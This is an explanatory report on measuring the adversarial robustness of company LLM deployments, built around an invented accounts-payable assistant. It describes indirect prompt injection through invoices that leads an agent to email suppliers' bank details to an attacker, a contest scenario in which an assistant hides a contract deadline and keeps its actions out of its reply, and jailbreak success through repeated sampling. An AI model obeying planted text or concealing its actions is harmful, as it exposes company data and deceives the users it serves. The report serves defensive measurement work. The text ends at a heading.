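# Measuring Adversarial Robustness in Business Deployments of Large Language Models

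## What adversarial robustness means for a business system

Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps to its intended behaviour when someone tries to make it misbehave. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives an example from before chatbots, in which small alterations to an image could make vision software mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Businesses now face the same problem with large language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Many companies have connected these models to mailboxes, document stores and internal databases, so an outsider who can get a document in front of the model may be able to influence what happens to the company's data.

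### How a company deployment is built

Companies rarely run a model on its own. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses the term "large language model system" for the model together with its prompts, the software that fetches documents, any memory, the tools, the monitoring and the people who operate it.

Suppose a company's accounts-payable department, which pays suppliers' bills, uses an assistant. The assistant reads 200,000 documents a year from outside the company, mostly invoices, statements and emailed questions about when a payment will arrive. It can look up supplier records, including contact names and bank details, and send email.

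When a supplier emails to ask about a late payment, ordinary software assembles a prompt for the model. The prompt starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer wrote for this job. The software then adds the supplier's email and any passages it has found in the company's document store (engineers call this step retrieval-augmented generation). The model produces text, which may include a request to use a tool, say to look up the supplier's record. The software runs the lookup, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating this until the reply is ready to send. A language model that can act through tools in this way is an agent.

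Two other parts of the system limit the damage when something goes wrong. Permissions determine which records the assistant can open and which addresses it can write to. Filters, which are smaller programs or other models, check text on its way in or out and can block it.

The same model can be safe in one system and dangerous in another. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe a string of text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. A company therefore needs to know how robust its whole system is, and a robustness figure for the model alone is at best one part of that assessment.

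### Why the model cannot tell instructions from data

The model receives everything in the prompt as one run of text, including the developer's instructions, the clerk's question and the supplier's email. Nothing in that text reliably marks which words carry authority.

Older technologies had this flaw too. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares it with the telephone network before the 1980s, which carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a person who whistled the right tone could command the switch. Engineers fixed that by moving the signals to a separate channel. Databases had a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into the name field of a web form. Developers addressed this by adopting queries that keep the user's input separate from the command, so the database engine treats the input as data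 whatever it contains.

No equivalent fix exists for language models. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why the comparison with databases is misleading. Databases distinguish commands from values, and developers can enforce that distinction. A language model only predicts what comes next from the text so far. Developers can make attacks harder by training the model to prioritize the system prompt, marking outside text as untrusted, or screening it for suspicious content. But the model still has no inherent distinction between instructions and data, and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate the vulnerability completely.

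If that is right, every assistant is vulnerable, so it is more useful to measure how often attacks work, and what the assistant can do when one does, than whether they work at all.

### The attacks

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the system, and indirect when the text is in content that the model reads, such as an email or a web page. Vassilev and colleagues note that in an indirect attack, the attacker is a third party and the person using the system is often the victim.

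For the accounts-payable assistant, the obvious danger is an invoice that contains instructions written for the model. When a clerk asks for a routine summary, the assistant reads the invoice and follows the instructions to look up another supplier's bank details and email them to an address the attacker controls. The clerk may see only the summary. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest that tested this kind of concealment. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent messages, and a planted passage in a marketing email leads it to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. To win, an attacker usually had to get the harmful action carried out and keep any sign of it out of the assistant's final reply.

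A jailbreak is an input a user gives a model to make it do what its developer's rules forbid. Sources disagree on how this relates to prompt injection. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, while Hashemi Natanzi and Tang separate the two but allow that one can be a means to the other. The distinction matters because companies buy systems based on these labels, and a model that refuses every forbidden request from its own users may still follow instructions in an invoice. Accounts-payable clerks have little reason to jailbreak their assistant, but anyone who can send the department an invoice can try an injection.

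Red teaming means attacking one's own system, by hand or by machine, to find out how it fails. Dziemian and colleagues ran a large red-teaming contest in which 464 participants attacked 13 models.

What an attacker gains from a successful injection depends on what the assistant can reach. Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can see private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. The accounts-payable assistant does all three. David C passes on the design rule that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the assistant from opening any record the supplier could not open, and from emailing anyone the supplier could not ask the company to email. It would also stop much of the work the department wanted done. A Sophos practitioner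 writing in SC Media in 2026 calls this danger the architectural cost of usefulness, which seems fair.

### Watching for attacks

Since some attacks will get through, companies also monitor their systems using telemetry, the records that systems produce automatically, such as prompts, tool calls, network traffic and alerts. David C recommends keeping enough telemetry to recognise suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's inputs and outputs. Failed tool calls deserve attention because an attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack, and the early ones leave traces.

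Nobody can read all of that by hand, so a detector has to pick out the cases to review. Its true positive rate is the share of real attacks that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Neither rate is very informative without the base rate, which is how common real attacks are among everything the system processes. Suppose that ten of the 200,000 documents carry an attack. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% would raise about 2,000 false alarms over the year, or eight every working day. Even if it caught all ten attacks, reviewers would still have to find them among the false alarms.

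### Leaks without an attacker

Company data can also reach an AI system without an attack. According to the NSW Reconstruction Authority, a state agency in Australia, between 12 and 15 March 2025 a temporary employee uploaded a spreadsheet of more than 12,000 rows to ChatGPT, which the agency had not authorised. The spreadsheet included names, addresses and dates of birth of people who had applied to a housing programme. The agency's early notice, *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*, said up to 3,000 people could be affected and reported no evidence that a third party had seen the data. Times News Group's *NSW authority's AI breach exposes 2000+ locals* later reported that the count had fallen to 2,031.

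This was shadow AI, meaning employees' use of AI tools or accounts that their organisation has not approved. In a September 2026 warning, the NCSC cited Microsoft research in which 71% of UK employees had used unapproved AI tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. That figure counts anyone who has ever used one, and many of them may never have pasted in anything confidential. Employees' reasons are mostly mundane. CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from 'shadow AI'* lists approved tools that do not meet people's needs and policies that are unclear or too strict.

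In the Australian case, no outsider planted any text, and there is no sign that ChatGPT did anything except what its user asked. Red-teaming ChatGPT would not have measured the chance of that upload. Strictly speaking, shadow AI is therefore a matter of exposure and falls outside adversarial robustness. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang reserve the word "attack" for an intentional act by an adversary, and Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures outside adversarial use from their catalogue. The person responsible is usually someone in a hurry, but some cases also involve an adversary, as when an employee uses a chatbot to steal data or a criminal breaks into the chatbot's provider after an upload.

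Even so, the two problems tend to end up on the same dashboard. Microsoft sells a tool that scores risky behaviour inside a company, and one of its ready-made policies is called "Risky AI usage". Microsoft's *Insider risk management policy templates* describes how this policy scores employees' visits to AI websites and the sensitive information in their prompts. Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific risk detection controls* adds that the same policy detects prompt injection against agents. The tool scores each person and agent separately, but a manager who wants one number for "AI risk" can easily combine the scores of careless employees and hijacked assistants.

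Combining prompt injection and shadow AI leaks into one score would be a mistake, because they have different denominators and different remedies. Injection depends on the documents an assistant reads and the privileges it holds. Shadow AI leaks depend on how many employees use which tools and what they paste into them. A company reduces these leaks with better approved tools, clearer rules and data loss prevention (DLP) software, which looks for sensitive data leaving the organisation. If a combined score drops from 60 to 50 because the accounts-payable team restricted its assistant's email, a director could reasonably but wrongly conclude that employees are pasting fewer customer lists into chatbots.

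### Robustness and risk

Even for injection alone, robustness is only part of what a business wants to know. Robustness concerns the chance that an attack succeeds, given that someone makes one. Risk also takes in how often attacks come, how often the company contains the harm, and what it costs when it does not. As a rough formula:

expected yearly loss = attacks per year × chance that an attack succeeds × share of successes that nobody contains × average cost of an uncontained success

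In an invented example, the accounts-payable assistant faces ten attacks a year, each with a 5% chance of success, for an average of 0.5 successful attacks a year. The company's other controls, such as a block on emails to unfamiliar addresses, stop 60% of successful attacks before they do harm. That leaves an average of 0.2 harmful incidents a year, or one every five years. If each incident costs $150,000, the expected loss is $30,000 a year.

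Now suppose a better-known company runs a more robust assistant, on which attacks succeed only 1% of the time, but receives 100 attacks a year. With the same controls, it should expect 0.4 harmful incidents a year, twice as many as the other company, even though its assistant is five times as robust by this measure. A buyer who compared the two assistants on test results alone would rank their robustness correctly but wrongly conclude that the better-known company faced less risk.

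The formula is crude because its terms affect one another. Criminals who learn that an assistant is easy to fool will send it more invoices. Skilled attackers also succeed more often than clumsy ones, so "the chance that an attack succeeds" is undefined until someone specifies which attackers are meant.

The contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran shows how much a test can differ from everyday conditions. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attack attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Participants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A fraudster writing to an accounts department would normally have neither advantage. Dziemian and colleagues therefore present their results as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, "rather than real-world attack frequencies". The bound does not cover attackers who adapt over several turns,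 because the study did not include them.

There is much less evidence about how often attacks occur. OWASP's 2026 list ranked prompt injection first among the risks of language model applications for the third year running, despite a relatively low number of recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Practitioners may be ranking what an attack could do, and the low count may partly reflect attacks that nobody noticed. The SC Media article likewise describes the best-known cases as mostly research demonstrations, but it also cites a Google study of public web pages that found 32% more malicious injection attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025. That growth rate does not give the number of attacks, and the study covered public web pages rather than invoices. The accounts-payable department would still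 have to find out for itself how many attacks it receives each year, if any.

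## Why most organisations have no robustness metric

A company can measure how often attacks on its assistant succeed by running test attacks and counting the successes. Few companies appear to have done this, but the evidence is indirect because large surveys have mostly covered related topics, such as whether a company reviews its AI tools or feels ready to secure them.

### What the surveys asked

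The gap predates chatbots. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews by Microsoft researchers with 28 organisations about attacks on their machine learning systems. At each organisation, the researchers interviewed a developer and whoever was responsible for security. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure these systems. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, which does not match its results.) One engineer asked for something close to a robustness metric, accepting that no system would be immune to spoofing but wanting to know "confidence levels and expected performance", and the worst that could happen.

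Most of the 28 organisations interviewed worked in fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity, so they probably took security more seriously than the average company. The interviews are now out of date, though. Interviewees picked their top worry from a list of attacks that did not include prompt injection.

The broadest recent figures come from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, written with Accenture, a consulting firm that sells security services. The survey had 804 respondents in 92 countries, including executives, academics and public-sector security leaders, according to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences* (2026). In the survey, 64% said their organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. The 64% was made up of 40% who reviewed their tools periodically and 24%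 who did so once.

A company that only sent each vendor a questionnaire could truthfully answer yes. An organisation that kept an up-to-date attack success rate (the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) would presumably also be among the 40% that reported periodic reviews. If the respondents are typical and answered accurately, roughly 40% of organisations at most have a current rate, and the true share is probably much lower.

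Cisco, a networking and security vendor, reports a gloomier number. Announcing its *State of AI Security 2026*, Cisco (2026) said that 83% of the organisations it surveyed had planned to deploy agents, but only 29% felt ready to do so securely. The announcement dates these figures to the start of 2025 and gives neither the sample size nor the survey question. An earlier press release, Cisco's *The Most AI-ready Companies Outpace Peers in the Race to Value* (2025), describes a survey of 8,000 senior leaders at organisations with more than 500 employees. It gives the same 83%, but says 31% were "fully equipped" to control and secure agents, and uses 29% for the share that had integrated AI into their security and identity systems. In both accounts, far more organisations planned to deploy agents than were ready to secure them. However, the 29% in the 2026 announcement measures how prepared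 people felt nearly two years ago, and its sample is hard to trace.

The AIUC-1 Consortium, which promotes a security standard for AI agents, published a briefing on the risks for 2026 with input from more than 40 security executives. According to Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*, only 21% of executives reported complete visibility into their agents' permissions, tool use or data access. The article does not describe the sample behind that figure, and the briefing takes at least one other figure from a survey by the accounting firm EY. If the 21% is even roughly right, most companies could not say what a successful attack would reach, even if they knew how likely it was to succeed.

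Many of these sponsors sell a remedy for the problem they describe, which gives them a reason to choose alarming questions. Respondents are tempted to make their own employer look competent, which biases the results in the opposite direction. Nobody knows how far the two biases cancel out. Results also depend heavily on who answers. In SANS Institute's *2026 AI Survey* (2026), half of security leaders believed their organisation had a formal AI programme, but practitioners disagreed. Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025), from another security vendor, states its limits more openly than most and warns readers to treat small percentage differences as directional.

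Surveys like these can't measure how often an attack would work, but they are reasonable evidence of what security staff worry about and whether a practice is spreading, especially when they repeat the same question. Their results are slightly more credible when surveys with different sponsors agree. Security Magazine reported that 33% of respondents to a 2025 survey by Cobalt, a security testing company, did no regular security assessments of their language model deployments, which is close to the 36% with no process in the Forum's survey.

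### The measure that image researchers have

Researchers who study image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories such as "cat" or "stop sign", have a standard measure of robustness. They take a set of labelled pictures and let an attacker alter each one, within a strict limit. A common limit is 8/255. Digital pictures usually store each colour in each pixel as a number from 0 to 255, and the attacker may move each number by at most 8, a change that people can barely see. The measure is the share of pictures that the program still labels correctly after the worst permitted change:

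robust accuracy = (number of pictures labelled correctly under every permitted change) ÷ (number of pictures tested)

Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 pictures right, and an attacker finds a change that fools it on 400 of those. Its robust accuracy is at most 50%, since a better attacker might have fooled it on more. Sometimes researchers can also prove that no permitted change would alter the classifier's answer. If they prove this for 300 of the remaining 500 pictures, the true figure lies between 30% and 50%. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) describes this pairing of attacks and proofs as the way to set upper and lower bounds on a model's robustness.

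The measure is narrow because a real attacker, such as someone putting a sticker on a stop sign, does not have to stay within a limit on pixel changes. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat resistance to small changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and note that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. Still, laboratories can compare their results if they use the same pictures and the same limit.

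### Why text and tools offer no such limit

The limit on pixel changes makes sense because the attacker has to leave the picture recognisably the same. If the attacker replaces a cat with a dog, "dog" is the correct answer. A fraudster who sends an invoice to the accounts-payable assistant has no original to stay close to. The invoice can say anything, at any length, and the assistant should still not reveal other suppliers' bank details. Rando and colleagues similarly argue that jailbreak behaviour is forbidden for every input, so no natural boundary separates the inputs worth testing from the rest.

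Counting changed characters does not give organisations a robustness metric, because a small edit can matter more than a large one. Swapping two digits in an account number can send a payment to a stranger, while rewriting an entire covering letter may change nothing important. Schwinn and colleagues also reject such distance measures for language models' outputs because they fail to capture meaning.

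A successful attack is also harder to define for a language model than for a classifier. A classifier's label is right or wrong, but people disagree about whether a piece of text is harmful. Giving the assistant tools makes success easier to judge in one respect, because testers can check a log to see whether it emailed the attacker. But tools also give the assistant many more ways to fail, and testers can count only the failures that someone thought to look for. For example, the assistant could send the bank details to an approved address that the attacker already controls, or tell a clerk that a manager has approved a fake invoice. It could also take three steps that are each permitted but together amount to fraud.

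Finding the worst attack is also difficult. An attacker who can see inside an image classifier can calculate which way to nudge each pixel, and this reliably breaks undefended models. The calculation works much less well on text, because words cannot change by small amounts. Rando et al. and Schwinn et al. both report that human attackers still outperformed automated methods. A low attack success rate may therefore mean only that the attack was weak.

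Image researchers check for that mistake by removing the limit on how much an attacker may change the picture. An attacker who can swap in a completely different picture should always win, so if the defence still seems to hold, something is wrong with the test. Schwinn and colleagues point out that this check does not carry over to language models, since even unrestricted attackers needed considerable manual effort to break them.

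### Why a result goes out of date

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an attack that fails once may succeed when repeated. Suppose an instruction planted in an invoice works 2% of the time. A tester who tries it once will probably record a safe result, but an attacker who sends it 50 times has about a 64% chance of at least one success, if the tries are independent.

The model can change after the test. Rando and colleagues describe developers who silently update their hosted models, often to block newly published attacks, so outsiders cannot tell which version they tested or whether a weakness persists. Some developers let customers stay on a fixed version, which helps until the developer retires it.

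Companies change their systems too. An accounts-payable team might test its assistant in March, when it can only read supplier records, and then let it edit them in June. The March tests would not include attempts to change a supplier's bank details, because the assistant could not do that yet. The March success rate may still be accurate for the attacks it covered, but it leaves out the attack that is now the most profitable. Omar Khawaja, a security executive at the data company Databricks, told Help Net Security that AI components change constantly, while existing security controls are designed for components that stay the same.

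Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password manager company 1Password, recommends in the same article that any change to the model, prompt or agent configuration automatically trigger a standard suite of attacks, with people investigating only the meaningful differences in the results. This is sound advice, but it makes the metric a running cost, and the 24% of organisations in the Forum's survey that assess a tool only once have not budgeted for it.

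### No shared record of failures

When researchers find a flaw in ordinary software, they can usually register it in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that gives each flaw an identification number. Security teams can then check whether the flaw affects their systems. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues urged researchers to register machine learning flaws in a similar way, but admitted that it was unclear how to score them.

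Flaws in language model products are only sometimes made public. In June 2025 Microsoft issued the number CVE-2025-32711 for a prompt injection flaw in its 365 Copilot assistant. But a developer that runs a model on its own servers can fix a flaw without asking customers to install anything, so it has less reason to announce the fix. According to Rando and colleagues, developers often do not report such changes. If one company's AI supplier quietly blocks a new invoice-based attack, other companies may never learn that the attack existed. Developers also differ in how much they disclose about their own robustness tests.

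Incidents are no easier to count. In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in Last Year* (2026), a fifth of organisations reported a security incident involving a language model, yet few such incidents are publicly documented. Part of the difference must come from respondents deciding for themselves what counts as an incident. Companies also have little to gain by publicising their own incidents.

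Without shared counts of real attacks, nobody can check whether systems that do well in tests suffer fewer of them. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab, told Help Net Security that there are not yet any large, long-term studies comparing incident rates under different security frameworks.

### Whose job it is

Several groups share responsibility for the accounts-payable assistant. The finance department owns the process, a product team writes the system prompt and chooses the tools, the security team tests the company's software, and an outside developer trains the model. Each could reasonably expect another to measure the assistant's robustness.

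Kumar and colleagues often met this expectation. Many security analysts assumed that the popular machine learning toolkits were already secure against attack, and one organisation that rented its models expected the provider to supply robust ones. The paper's proposals also divide the work. Developers would assess the impact of an attack by threat modelling (working out who might attack and what they want), while an independent red team would help assess its likelihood. This division is sensible if somebody has the job of combining the two assessments.

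Organisations are also short of skills. Pentera, which sells security testing, surveyed 300 US security leaders for its *AI Security & Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026). Half named a lack of in-house expertise as a top barrier to securing AI, and 75% were using their existing controls to protect it.

### Standards that require measurement without naming a measure

A standards body could settle some of this by specifying a test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, but it does not prescribe a set of attacks or an acceptable success rate. Its "Measure" section tells organisations to choose metrics for their most significant risks, evaluate and document security and resilience, and record any risks they cannot measure. A company could therefore follow the framework by running thousands of attacks a month or by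 documenting why it has no robustness figure.

Help Net Security's article on the AIUC-1 briefing makes a similar complaint about NIST's framework and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Both provide for risk committees and documentation, but not for specifics such as logging prompt injections. The consortium has its own standard to promote, but the complaint seems fair. *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, a University of Washington master's thesis (Jannawar, 2026), finds nothing on prompt injection in SOC 2 or ISO 27001, two of the best-known security audits that business customers commonly request.

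Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which is legally binding, requires "high-risk" AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour. It sets no numerical threshold for "appropriate", but directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

The standards for Article 15 of the EU AI Act are late. The article would have applied from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or education. In July 2026 the European Union moved that date to 2 December 2027, citing the delay in standards among its reasons, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. On the old timetable, companies would have had to demonstrate compliance without finished benchmarks, as the law firm Cooley explains in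 *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). An assistant that answers suppliers' questions about invoices would probably not count as high-risk, so its owners may never have to meet Article 15.

### Whether the real obstacle is priority

Some practitioners think usable measures already exist. Amy Chang, who leads AI threat research at Cisco, says in Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* that jailbreak success rates are still valid indicators of a model's robustness, and that companies can separately track how well it resists attacks spread over several turns. She would match the measures to the company's experience, and thinks a company that has only begun to use language models doesn't need detailed agent monitoring. The contest run by Dziemian and colleagues also produced a success rate for each of 13 models, so measurement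 is possible under stated conditions.

Measuring robustness need not be very expensive either. Jannawar built an automated testing suite with 279 attack prompts as a thesis project. According to Help Net Security, Koyejo's lab chose its automated attacks more carefully and used 42% to 58% less computation than naive methods.

There is good evidence that organisations' priorities help explain why most have no robustness metric. All 28 organisations told Kumar and colleagues that the security of their AI systems was important to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) summarises a study by Boenisch and colleagues, who interviewed 72 participants and likewise concluded that practitioners put functionality first and gave security little attention.

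Cobalt's testing records are stronger evidence than opinions because they show what its clients did. Cobalt's *The LLM Security Blind Spot* reports that clients had fixed only 21% of the serious flaws that testers found in language model applications, compared with 69% of serious flaws across all types of test. In April 2026, Cobalt reported a fix rate of 38% for high-risk language model flaws, still the lowest for any type of application. A company that leaves known flaws open is unlikely to be held back by the lack of a better metric. However, some of these flaws may have no complete fix, or may lie in a model that the client does not control.

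The thesis also shows that a low-cost metric can mislead. Some of the systems Jannawar tested withstood every prompt in the fixed library, which a company might have reported as an attack success rate of 0%. The software then generated new prompts by repeatedly altering earlier ones and keeping those that came closest to working, and it got past these systems' defences within three to five rounds.

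Many companies have no robustness figure because measuring it is a low priority, and the technical problems make existing figures hard to compare or rely on. Schwinn and colleagues recommend measuring specific kinds of failure one at a time, alongside broader assessments. The accounts-payable team could start by measuring what share of a fixed set of planted invoices get its assistant to email bank details outside the company. Other companies would have little use for that number, but the team could use it to check whether last week's change to the system prompt had made the assistant easier to fool.

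## Deciding exactly what to measure

The accounts-payable team wants to measure the share of planted invoices that get its assistant to email bank details outside the company. Two testers could follow that description and report very different numbers. One might send each invoice once to the model alone, while the other might send each invoice 50 times to the complete system and count the attack as successful if any attempt works. The team has to specify the procedure before testing, because the results alone won't show which one a tester used.

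### The quantity behind the rate

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction from statistics to explain what an attack success rate is. The rate a test produces is an estimate, and the exact quantity the tester wants to know is the estimand. In a medical trial, the estimate might be that 65% of patients on a new drug survived for three years, while the estimand is the three-year survival rate among everyone who might take the drug. Similarly, 25 successes in 500 attempts describes only those 500 attempts, while the company mostly cares about attacks that haven't happened yet.

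Chouldechova and colleagues, all of them at Microsoft, define the estimand through what they call a probabilistic threat model. It has three parts:

- a success criterion, which determines whether a given response counts as a success for the attacker
- a distribution of attacker goals, meaning which goals are in scope and how common each one is
- the conditions, such as what the attacker knows, what resources they have and how the target system is set up

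The tester also needs a rule for combining attempts into one figure. For example, the tester might make one attempt at each goal, or make many and count the goal as reached if any attempt works.

In practice, a finite list of test cases stands in for the distribution of goals, and a judge (a person, program or model) stands in for the success criterion. Judges make errors, which testers have to measure separately. A precise criterion can still be a poor one. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting a response as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus", a rule that anyone could apply consistently but that has nothing to do with safety.

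Not all red teaming needs these definitions. A single successful attack, such as an invoice that causes the assistant to reveal bank details, proves the assistant has a weakness, and the team can start fixing it without knowing how often the attack works. The definitions matter when someone wants to compare measurements, for instance to check whether a fix worked.

### When two rates can be compared

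Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing attack success rates. The estimands (the quantities being estimated) must be comparable, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its estimand. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first requirement, however many patients took part. Papers on jailbreaks make similar comparisons fairly often.

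Their main example is a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, who compared two ways of jailbreaking Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. The study reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for an established one. The new method put each harmful request to the model eight times under each of 49 settings, and a program picked the most promising of the 392 answers. The established method took 500 rounds to refine a string of characters to add to the request, then got a single answer.

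With that many tries, even a feeble attack looks strong. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. If an attack works 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 392 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. The 0.89 estimated how often at least one of 392 answers was harmful, while the 0.31 estimated how often a single answer was. The new method may still be better, but we can't tell from these two numbers. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would also give the rival 392 tries, using the strings it produced along the way.

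They also tested how often an attacker could succeed by repeating a request without any jailbreak. They took 160 supposedly harmful requests from a study by Chu and colleagues and sent each one, unaltered, to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times. They used a high temperature, which makes the model choose words more randomly. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the original study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on the same model, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. Still, a jailbreak that needs 50 tries should at least succeed more often than sending the unaltered request 50 times.

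These are old models, and newer ones may gain less from plain repetition. The arithmetic applies to any system that answers partly at random.

The 160 requests also illustrate the second requirement, validity. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which is hard to call harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about safety. The accounts-payable team could make the same mistake by including a test invoice that asks the assistant to confirm the sender's own bank details, since a supplier may reasonably ask for that.

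### Why an average can mislead

The formula for k attempts applies to one scenario, meaning one task with one attacker goal. It gives wrong results when testers replace p with an average over many scenarios.

Suppose the team tests 100 scenarios and 2% of single attempts succeed. If every scenario has the same 2% chance, an attacker with 50 independent tries at each will succeed in about 64% of the scenarios. The average would also be 2% if attempts succeeded half the time in four scenarios and never in the other 96, but 50 tries would then succeed in only about 4% of scenarios. The two cases need different remedies. In the second, the team should find out what the four scenarios have in common, because a fraudster who discovers one of them can rely on it.

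If attempts within each scenario are independent, putting the average into the formula gives an answer that is either right or too high, because extra attempts add little in scenarios where attempts already succeed easily and nothing in those where they never succeed.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical blog post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, using planted instructions with five different goals. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If each attempt had a 57% chance of success in every case, at least one of the 25 would have succeeded in practically every case, so a good share of the cases must have been very resistant to those attacks.

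Chouldechova and colleagues found the reverse pattern when they varied the temperature of the Llama 2 models. The average success rate on one try stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose with the temperature. Many requests became slightly less likely to succeed on a single try, but others went from almost no chance to a small one, and a small chance on each try becomes a much larger chance over 49 tries.

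Rankings can therefore change with the number of tries. In Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, one attack on GPT-4.1-mini was less successful than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. The paper also offers a way to forecast success over many tries from a smaller test. It assumes that the chances of success in different scenarios follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, and fits that curve to the number of successes in each scenario. The forecast is then:

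share reached in N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − share reached in n tries) × (n/N)^α

Here n is the number of tries in the test, N is the larger number of tries being forecast, and α comes from the fitted curve. A low α means that attacks almost never succeed in many scenarios, so extra tries raise the success rate slowly. If attackers succeed in 40% of scenarios within 100 tries, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 76% with an α of 0.4 and 52% with an α of 0.1.

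Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. But the fitted curve describes one set of requests, one attack method and one judge, so a team that adds new scenarios or changes its filters has to fit it again.

### The whole system or the model alone

The accounts-payable team wants to know how robust its own assistant is, so it should test the complete system, including the system prompt, document search, tools, permissions and filters. Testing the model alone makes sense when the team is choosing between models, but it leaves out most of what the team can change.

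The model's settings belong in the specification along with its name, because they can change the results substantially. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports on Cisco's 2026 tests of 15 models from five developers. In those tests, turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, in which the model works through a problem before it answers, roughly halved the success rate of attacks spread over several messages, a drop of more than 40 percentage points.

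The team must also decide which controls count as part of the system, and this choice has to fit the later risk calculation. The formula for expected yearly loss treats the company's block on emails to unfamiliar addresses as containment. If testers leave the block on and count only emails that get out, they will count its effect twice, once in the success rate and again in the formula. The team therefore switches the block off in the test environment, counts every attempt by the assistant to send the email, and tests the block separately.

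### What the attacker can see and control

The contest run by Dziemian and colleagues is a good model for deciding what to measure. Each scenario specified an ordinary task for the user, where the attacker's text would appear, the harmful action and the criteria for success. The attacker controlled a fixed part of one outside source, such as an email or a web page. The rules also stated what contestants could see, which was more than a real fraudster could normally see.

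For the accounts-payable assistant, the likely attacker is an outsider who can write anything in an invoice. The outsider may guess that a language model will read it and that the model can look up suppliers, but cannot see the system prompt or the clerk's conversation. The assistant's summary goes to the clerk, so the attacker doesn't know that an attack has worked until an email arrives. A dishonest employee who has read the system prompt would have a better chance of succeeding, and the team should measure that case separately if it is a concern.

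Attack success rates can change a lot when the attacker can exchange several messages with the target. In Cisco's tests, the rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from low single digits for one-message attacks to nearly 25% for attacks over several messages, and the rate against Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% to 73%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was relatively easy to break with a single message but had the lowest rate of all 15 models, about 8%, over several. A buyer could have picked a different model depending on which test they read. Cisco was trying to draw forbidden answers from chatbots, so these rates don't apply to attacks through invoices. But the assistant also answers suppliers' emails, which lets an attacker hold a conversation with it. Those attacks need a separate success rate from attacks that rely on a single invoice.

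### Which harmful action counts

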